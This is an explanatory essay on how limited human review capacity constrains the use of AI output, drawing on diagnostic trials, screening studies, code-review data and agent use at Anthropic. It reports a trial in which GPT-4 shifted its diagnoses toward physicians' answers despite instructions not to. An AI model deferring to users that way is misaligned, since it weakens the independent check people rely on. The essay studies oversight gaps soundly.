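Better prompting can explain how physicians match an AI, which they could also do by copying its every answer. It can't explain how they would beat the AI, because that requires recognising its errors and knowing the right answer. The written cases made this difficult because they gave physicians no information that GPT-4 lacked. Physicians had no patient to question or examine, and a clinician had already picked out the relevant facts. Partly for this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against concluding from their trial that AI should diagnose without a physician.

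The AI's own scores are also less certain than the physicians'. GPT-4's 92% comes from three attempts at the six cases, and its 16-point lead over the physicians without AI has a confidence interval from 2 to 30. Everett and colleagues graded 30 AI answers and report the score as 90% in one place and 87% in another, probably a median and a mean. The difference in their trial between the AI and the physicians who used it could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The physicians may therefore have slightly improved on the AI's performance or slightly reduced it.

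Physicians can also give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them at ranking chest X-rays by the likelihood of disease, but AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy because they underweighted its output. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. This fits the general pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' syntheses.

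The AI did not clearly save time either. The 46-second difference between median times in the 2024 trial could be due to chance, and physicians in the patient-care trial took longer with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues pooled three studies and found that physicians took 0.4 minutes longer with AI, with an interval from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost. Physicians in the diagnostic trials still spent around ten minutes on each case, so a faster model would have saved little time.

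### Wrong advice and too little time

A simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, deliberately included wrong AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without any advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used an AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with the AI's estimate beside each image. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

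In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 turned a correct assessment into a wrong one. Yet with the AI's help, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because a small change near 25% can make a correct assessment wrong, while a large improvement that doesn't cross the line isn't counted.

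The 38 harmful changes make up 7% of the 560 assisted assessments. The share of the AI's errors that experts accepted must be higher, since the 560 include images on which the AI was right. However, no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may have happened only because people don't give exactly the same estimate twice.

Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent. There were 19 in 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. In these cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such widely spread errors, that difference is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. There is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI in general. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from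 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = 0.017). A shortage of review capacity can therefore affect judgment, because people with less time to check advice also give it more weight.

People can also be worse at catching AI errors when correcting them takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's annotations. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong annotations. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who viewed it favourably, and these attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. The experiment did not involve medical decisions, but a physician who rejects advice may also have to do more work, such as ordering another test.

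Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but not conclusive. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, an analysis of physicians' notes found little to distinguish consultations that followed a chatbot's assessment from those that did not (p = 0.81). This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how physicians respond when the chatbot is wrong, which is when automation bias would do harm. According to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions in everyday practice but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

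### Rare errors and fading skills

As an AI improves, its reviewer sees fewer errors, and people often miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later found the same low-prevalence effect in breast screening. Radiologists missed 30% of cancers in test cases hidden among their routine work, where cancer is rare, but 12% in the same cases when half of the images showed cancer.

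If these search results carried over to the review of AI output, a reviewer checking 10,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time would miss 160 of its 1,000 errors. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer would miss 30 of 100 errors. A tenfold reduction in the AI's errors would therefore reduce the errors in the final output only about fivefold.

The spoil rate may fall as well. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues attributed much of the effect to people becoming less willing to report a target, which also reduced false alarms. A reviewer who behaved the same way would catch fewer errors but also overrule fewer correct outputs. Whether the reviewer is still useful then depends on which rate falls faster, and we can't determine that for diagnostic advice from search experiments with baggage images.

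The most discussed medical evidence for the loss of skill that Bainbridge expected comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. While it is running, the AI can raise the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial with 685 patients in which AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another with 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

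Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Once the endoscopists had started to use AI, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the decline. Critics, including Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres also became much busier. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so endoscopists may have been more tired or had less time. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation. Three months seems a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have come to expect the AI's markers and looked less carefully without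 them. That would lower the catch rate just as much but might be easier to reverse.

### Mammography: AI that directs attention

The strongest evidence for combining physicians with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 100,000 women in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the intervention group, the AI gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

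Sánchez brings together the trial's three analyses. Among all 105,934 participants, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload was 44.2% lower. Higher detection could mean finding more harmless tumours, so the latest analysis, from 2026, looked at interval cancers, which come to light between two screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This showed that AI-supported reading was no worse by the trial's standard, but not that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

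So the same radiologists could screen about 1.8 times as many women if each reading took as long as before. MASAI made this possible by using the AI's score to choose which examinations needed a second radiologist, whereas in the diagnostic trials the AI gave a second opinion on every case and the physician had to decide whether to believe it. Radiologists in MASAI could also see from the score which examinations were more likely to show cancer. This may have reduced the low-prevalence effect, although the trial did not test it.

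MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists without it. However, the trial had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it does not show that the remaining radiologist improves on the AI. It was also not designed to measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

Radiologists in such a system are still vulnerable to bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced readers assessed 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologist is therefore a weak safeguard against the AI's errors, though this is consistent with MASAI, where the benefits of good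 advice could outweigh the harm of occasional bad advice.

Some AI screening systems work without a specialist checking their results. Sánchez describes a trial of one that looked for eye disease in 900 people with diabetes. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Specialists' reading time doesn't limit such a system, but no one corrects its errors at that stage.

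### Remedies and their costs

A common proposal is to make people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs that force people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which matters if clinicians can choose their tools or click through a step they dislike.

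In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did not measurably benefit from answering before they saw the AI's advice. Their overall scores were similar to those of physicians who saw it first, but they scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

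Part of the problem was that GPT-4 received the physicians' answers before it gave its own, and its answers shifted towards theirs. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in its analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. Instructions to ignore the physician's answers did not fully prevent this. Designers could avoid the problem by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answers.

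GPT-4 was usually right in this trial, so physicians gained by following it, and the trial was a poor test of whether deciding first protects them from the AI's errors. That benefit should appear in the cases where the AI is wrong, which Everett and colleagues do not report separately. The physicians in the CORA study all decided first, and they still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers when CORA disagreed and was wrong.

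Explanations have not reliably protected physicians from wrong AI advice. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study they cite, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. Reading an explanation also takes time, so it can leave less time for review without improving judgment. Training has not solved the problem either, since physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a language model in a trial that Sánchez includes.

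Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had found them. A hospital could similarly mix known errors into a reviewer's work to help them catch rare errors, but the reviewer would spend time on cases that help no patient and might raise more false alarms.

In *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar proposes dividing the cases between the AI and clinicians instead. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure. Uncertain AI advice made the radiologists in his experiment perform worse, which is a good reason to withhold it. This would also save reading time, but no clinician would check the cases in which the AI was confident and wrong.

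## A software company that doubled its output: who reviewed the code

In the medical trials, each case waited until a physician had decided. When work arrives faster than people can check it, a company can instead check less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company that ended up doing this. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and colleagues normally review it before anyone merges it into the product.

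The company has several hundred engineers and sells customer-support software to other businesses. It paid for AI coding tools without limiting how much anyone used them. He and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound, not an industry average.

### Twice as many pull requests

He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs from two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. They did this because early adopters had been far more productive than other developers even before they adopted, so comparing AI users with everyone else would have been misleading. This analysis covers the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113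 of whom never adopted either tool.

The comparison assumes that without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they adopted, which supports the assumption. The assumption would still fail if the keenest developers started using AI and working longer hours in the same month.

In the preferred model, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they adopted AI and then kept growing with use. By April 2026, the two effects together had raised it to 1.46 times its earlier level. Raw output rose more, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement, but that increase also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company.

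AI's share of the increase is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average effects of 14% and 18%, and either figure could be due to chance. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. But some of that apparent growth may not come from AI, because developers who produce more code for any reason also accumulate more AI-written lines.

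The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the code mattered more. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

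### Where the reviews went

Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Output per developer only doubled, so the number of active developers must also have grown by about half. The company had roughly as many reviewers per developer as before, but each developer now submitted twice as many pull requests.

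He and colleagues call a review substantive if it includes a comment written by a person, and an approval silent if it does not. The share of pull requests with a substantive review fell from 39% to 21%, and the share with any human review from 89% to 68%. Automated review by AI rose from 19% to 84% and overtook human review within months of the announcement. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, these percentages imply roughly the following numbers:

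| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

The number of substantive reviews done by people therefore rose by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

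Review capacity therefore limited the number of careful reviews, but not the number of merged pull requests. A reviewer can approve a change in seconds, and late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The target counted merged pull requests whether or not anyone had read them.

Before the company made these changes, the limit caused delays. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from the first saved change to the merge. This figure fell in early 2026 because fewer pull requests went through substantive human review. Those that did still took longer than before the increase. The slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours before the increase, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026.

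AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They drew 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. These comparisons rely on the company's labelling of which pull requests were AI-written, and those may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

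A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read all of it and had nothing to add, particularly if an AI reviewer had already pointed out the obvious problems. Because He and colleagues did not measure reading time, they can't tell how many silent approvals followed a proper reading.

### What flat revert rates show about quality

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, usually because it broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas they should have become more common if weaker review had let through a lot of bad code. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues.

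It is weak evidence against a gradual one. Suppose that 5% of pull requests contain a defect, that substantive reviews catch 60% of these, and that silent approvals and AI reviewers catch none. If 39% of pull requests get a substantive review, 3.8% of all pull requests go into the product with a defect. If only 21% get one, 4.4% do. The share of pull requests with a substantive review falls by almost half, but the defect rate rises by only about a seventh, because most pull requests never got such a review. Only some defects lead to reverts, so the revert rate might hardly change.

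The number of defects would grow much more than the defect rate. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, the product would receive about 3.5 times as many defects. Even if the rate did not change, there would be three times as many defects for users to run into and for someone to repair.

By April 2026, He and colleagues estimate, AI use had multiplied each developer's bug-fix pull requests by 2.6 and pull requests of all kinds by 1.8. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't say whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. AI tools also write more consistent titles, which makes fixes easier to count.

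Reverts may have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught the errors that people used to catch, or because human comments had never prevented many reverts. The company did not assign pull requests to human or automated review at random, so its records cannot distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, flat reverts are weak evidence that the code is secure or easy to maintain, since security flaws and maintenance problems can take much longer to cause trouble.

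### Review in open-source AI projects

Open-source projects review their code in public, so they offer a check on whether this company was unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. AI coding tools often leave traces in the code's history, and by the last quarter of that period about 17% of pull requests had them. The true share of AI-assisted work is higher, since many tools leave no trace.

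People reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests without AI traces, much as they had in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with AI traces was lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But these figures count every pull request equally, so a few busy projects that merge a lot of AI-written code with little review can pull the rate down. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of core contributors, the gap disappeared. In June 2026, the rates with and without AI traces were 71.2% and 78.8% before weighting, and 78.1% and 78.2% after. The gap therefore seems to reflect differences between projects more than a general habit of merging AI-written code without review.

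Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to a quarterly median of 40%. Bodkin and colleagues call the account holders "fleet operators" but define them only by volume, so the low rate is not evidence about people who run many AI agents. The low rate still matters for overall oversight because these accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

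Reviewers also commented less per line of code. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests without AI traces, and to 36% for those with them. Part of this decline comes from longer pull requests. Outside the 42 high-volume accounts, the study's monthly counts imply that the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines in March 2024 to 640 in June 2026, while the average number of comments on it fell from 1.4 to 1.1. The number of lines per comment therefore more than doubled.

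*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a trend towards more review. Among merged pull requests written by agents in public projects, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the level for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written pull requests. Agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

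So AI-written code did not make the company's sharp fall in human review inevitable. Open-source maintainers don't usually have a target for merged pull requests, and they can leave a contribution waiting as long as they like.

### What reviewers say and what they do about it

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590. Among those who commented on the change, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

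AI review did not clearly relieve the pressure on reviewers. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for reviewing, but they found it no easier to keep up than the others did, and if anything slightly harder. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that the tools made things worse. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), which can be true even if they struggle to keep up, because the volume of code may grow faster than the speed of reviewing. But 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Only 9% of the people contacted responded, and their answers are impressions, not measurements of performance.

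In the same survey, 71% said they now concentrated more on higher-level matters, such as a change's design and purpose. This is a sensible use of scarce attention if tools can reliably handle the details, but people may stop learning how the code works. Bainbridge had a similar worry about plant operators. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to label 3,100 blog articles and online discussions about code review, and built a causal theory from them. In this theory, heavy load leads to shallow reviews, which leave people with a poorer understanding of the code, and that makes their next review less effective. The theory summarises arguments by practitioners, some of whom sell review tools, and still needs testing.

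Some teams move checking to an earlier stage or automate it with ordinary software. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners whose teams used written specifications, automated tests and build systems that reject code breaking a rule. Each rule takes effort to write, but then applies to any number of pull requests. The interviewees still wanted people to judge architecture and long-term maintenance, because they could not turn every convention into a rule.

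One of the five, a software architect, said reviewing an AI's implementation took him three to four times as long as the AI took to generate it. At that ratio, an AI that wrote code instantly would make generation and review together only 25 to 33% faster. He also estimated that two-thirds of the time went into refining specifications, and a faster AI would not shorten that work either.

Another response is to accept less code. The essay *The Final Bottleneck* compares review to a queue that overflows when work arrives faster than it leaves, and gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 open pull requests. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people who aren't already trusted. This protects the reviewers but gives up some of the extra output. The essay also predicts that even if machines do all the reviewing, people will remain a bottleneck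 as long as a person has to answer for the result.

### Bun: too much code to read

Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, is a striking case of code that nobody could have read in time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026), Bun's creator describes moving it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

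Bun's port from Zig to Rust took 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 parallel Claude agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two of those days. None of the new code compiled at first, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

At an assumed rate of 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,785 hours, or almost 45 40-hour weeks, to review 535,496 lines. The conclusion hardly depends on the exact rate. Finishing in 11 days, even without sleeping, would require reading more than 2,000 lines an hour. The actual task would have been about twice as large, because the finished pull request added over a million lines.

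Sumner relied on other checks. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that Bun had a test suite with a million assertions, each checking a detail of the program's behaviour. The tests did not depend on the programming language, so they could show whether the Rust version behaved like the Zig version. Each set of changes also went through two AI reviews for faults before the agents saved it. Sumner read the output of the agents' workflows, and when he found a problem, he had Claude change the process that produced the code. One such correction could affect thousands of lines, whereas a comment on a pull request usually affects a few.

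Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison found a version number in his own copy that supports the claim that Claude Code had switched to the Rust version. Wide use without obvious trouble is good evidence that the port basically works. But three weeks of use, reported by an employee of the company that made the model, is weaker evidence about rare faults and security.

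Bun was also an unusually favourable case. The old program defined what the new one should do, and years of earlier work had produced the tests. In Liang's terms, very few decisions were novel, and automated tests did much of the checking. A new product has no old version to match, so someone has to decide what the tests should require. Passing the tests also doesn't show that people can understand the code well enough to maintain it.

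### More code, but how much more software?

Neither pull requests nor lines of code measure what users get, and the study by He and colleagues had no measure of what the additional code achieved. Lines per pull request rose at the company while files per pull request did not, which may mean that AI wrote longer code for the same changes. Monthly spending on Claude Code went from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer grew about 1.7 times. AI spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, not counting anyone's working time.

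Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked further along the process, to software releases, and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what could produce this gap. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole process only 1.3 times as fast, the work that did not speed up must have taken about 64% of the original time. That work would include review, along with deciding what to build, testing it and preparing the release.

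This is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of the range and more coding activity is not the same as faster coding. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a team that puts more changes into each release could deliver much more without releasing more often.

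## Directing AI agents at Anthropic: sessions that wait for people

The Bun port had one person in charge. At Anthropic, directing agents is now part of many jobs, including some in law, sales and finance. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) conclude that human attention is now "the bottleneck for agent output". They base this on the company's internal data, a staff survey and interviews with 17 employees.

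### Six agent hours for every human hour

In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more hours in total than its employees for the first time. That total includes autonomous agents, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. By August, interactive agents alone, which individual employees direct, were working six hours for every employee hour. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* puts the ratio in research organisations at 19 to one. But in interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person.

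How these two figures fit together depends on whether agent hours include time spent waiting. If they do, the average employee has six sessions open, of which only 1.2 are working at any moment. If they don't, the average employee has 30 sessions open, of which six are working. Either way, agent hours are a poor measure of output, because a faster model finishes the same job in fewer hours. Better agents could therefore lower the ratio of agent hours to employee hours without producing any less.

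The 80% is just as sensitive to what counts as waiting. An agent that has finished its job and sits in an open window is waiting for input, but it isn't delaying any work. Nights and weekends matter even more. Suppose nine one-hour sessions each include 12 minutes of waiting, and in a tenth the agent works for an hour and then sits idle for 29 hours until someone comes back. Together the ten sessions spend 79% of their time waiting, although the figure for nine of them is only 20%. A measure of how long work really waits for people would have to leave out nights, long breaks and finished jobs.

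### One session waits while others continue

Taken at face value, an 80% wait means that in a ten-minute session the agent works for two minutes and waits for eight. If the person always answered instantly, the session would take two minutes, so quicker answers could make it at most five times faster. Halving the wait would make it 1.7 times faster. A faster agent would help much less. By Amdahl's law, even an agent that needed no time at all would make the session only 1.25 times faster.

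This is a limit on one session, not on what a person can get done in a day, because sessions can overlap. Say that each answer takes a minute of the person's attention and gives the agent enough to do for two minutes:

| Sessions open | Share of time each one waits | Answers per hour | Agent work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 20 | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 33% | 60 | 2 hours |
| 10 | 80% | 60 | 2 hours |
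| 20 | 90% | 60 | 2 hours |

With three sessions, the person is fully occupied. Opening seven more raises the share of time that sessions spend waiting to 80% without increasing output. In practice, a few spare sessions are useful because answers and agents' tasks vary in length. Still, the example shows why a long wait doesn't measure lost work. An 80% wait could come from someone with too many sessions, or from someone with one session who spends most of the day on other things.

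In the example, each minute of a person's attention starts two minutes of agent work, and this ratio limits total output. If agents could work for 12 minutes between answers, the same person could keep 12 of them busy instead of two. Better models that need help less often can therefore raise total output, even if they do little to shorten the delay in each session.

It is also unclear how much an idle agent matters. A model waiting for an answer uses hardly any computing power, whereas a waiting employee still draws a salary. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

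Some delays do matter, and agents are bad at indicating which. One engineer compared them to children who sound equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this with a paper from about twenty years ago by Klein, Woods and colleagues, which argued that an automated teammate needs some model of what the people around it are doing and believe. Without one, it can't tell when an interruption is worthwhile. If ten requests each need a minute and the urgent one is last, it waits nine minutes. Sorting the requests by urgency would remove that delay without taking more of the person's time, as long as the sorting is reliable.

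### More output than anyone could read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimate how long employees would need to read everything that their interactive agents produce in a week:

| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Sales | 35 hours | 88% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
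| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

Reading everything would take about half the working week for non-technical employees overall. In engineering and research, it would take more than the 168 hours in a week. These figures are hypothetical and don't measure how long anyone spends reading.

The calculation converts tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces, into reading time by assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, 424 hours of reading covers about 6.4 million words. An engineer who read agents' output for ten hours a week would see 2.4% of it.

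This estimate could overstate or understate how much review the work needs. Agents' output can include commands, working notes and drafts that they later replace, and nobody needs to read most of that. But 250 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose. Checking a contract or a piece of code takes longer, and may require consulting other documents. The estimate does show that people could not read all the output as a safeguard in engineering, though they still could in marketing.

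Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, which means building tools to track agents, monitoring them and coordinating their tasks. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein reports 29% for infrastructure teams, the highest of any group. Meta-work is mostly an attempt to make better use of people's limited attention. For example, staff have set up agents that sort other agents' requests and agents that review other agents' work.

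The increase is measured in sessions, not working hours, so it doesn't mean that employees now spend 22% of their day managing agents. They can also recover some of the time they spend on this work. An hour spent on a sorting tool that saves ten minutes a day is recovered after six days. Having one agent review another also reduces how much people have to read, but two agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistakes.

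People also spend more time with one another. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee's time in meetings rose by 20% in a year. This is partly because the company has grown and hired more people for non-technical roles. But meeting time rose by 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. That would make sense if agents had taken over much of the coding and left people with the decisions they have to make together.

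### How much more gets done

Output per employee has risen despite any limit on attention. Between December 2025 and May 2026, commits (saved changes to code) per engineer rose to 5.1 times their earlier level. Contracts processed per legal employee rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, deals per salesperson to 1.7 times, and both hires per recruiter and invoices per accounts-payable employee to 1.4 times.

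An agent and one engineer can produce a commit, but a deal needs a customer and a hire needs a candidate, and neither has become five times faster. Customers and candidates are outside the company, so Anthropic can't remove the delay by reorganising its own staff. However, not all of the growth is due to AI. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, and salespeople close more deals when demand for their product rises, with or without an agent.

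Wilmers and colleagues have a better comparison for code. They followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not during the period, and found that output rose sharply after adoption. AI-written and human-written code did not differ significantly in how often people later deleted it, removed it because of a bug or reverted it. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers who adopt agents may already be more productive or have larger projects, and that more code isn't necessarily better code. Like the revert rate in He and colleagues' study, these indicators would miss faults that take a long time to appear.

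Anthropic is an unusual company to generalise from. It sells the agents it studied, it published the study while preparing to list its shares, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the other two are a professor at MIT and a data scientist at Atlassian, and that the authors warn against expecting the rest of the economy to copy many of the company's practices.

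Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory followed this with Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. This fits the idea that adding agents achieves less when people's roles stay the same. But all 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, and interviews can't establish whether their agents wait as long as Anthropic's do.

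### People decide what to do, Claude decides how

The time people spend on agents doesn't show what they contribute. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines their contribution in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished, while execution decisions concerned which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

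On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, the person wrote an instruction and Claude carried out an average of around ten actions.

Claude did more between instructions when it did the planning. In sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, compared with about eight where the person made over 80% of the execution decisions. In principle, longer runs would let one person direct more agents at once. But people may hand over the planning mainly when a task is simple or familiar, so the difference does not show that they could do so for every task.

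People's expertise also affected how much work each instruction set off. Anthropic had Claude rate how well each person seemed to understand the task. An instruction from a novice set off about five actions and 600 words of output, and one from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Most of this gap came from other differences, such as the kind of work and the model in use. After adjusting for these, each of the four steps from novice to expert increased actions by 9% and output by 13%, or about 41% and 63% in total.

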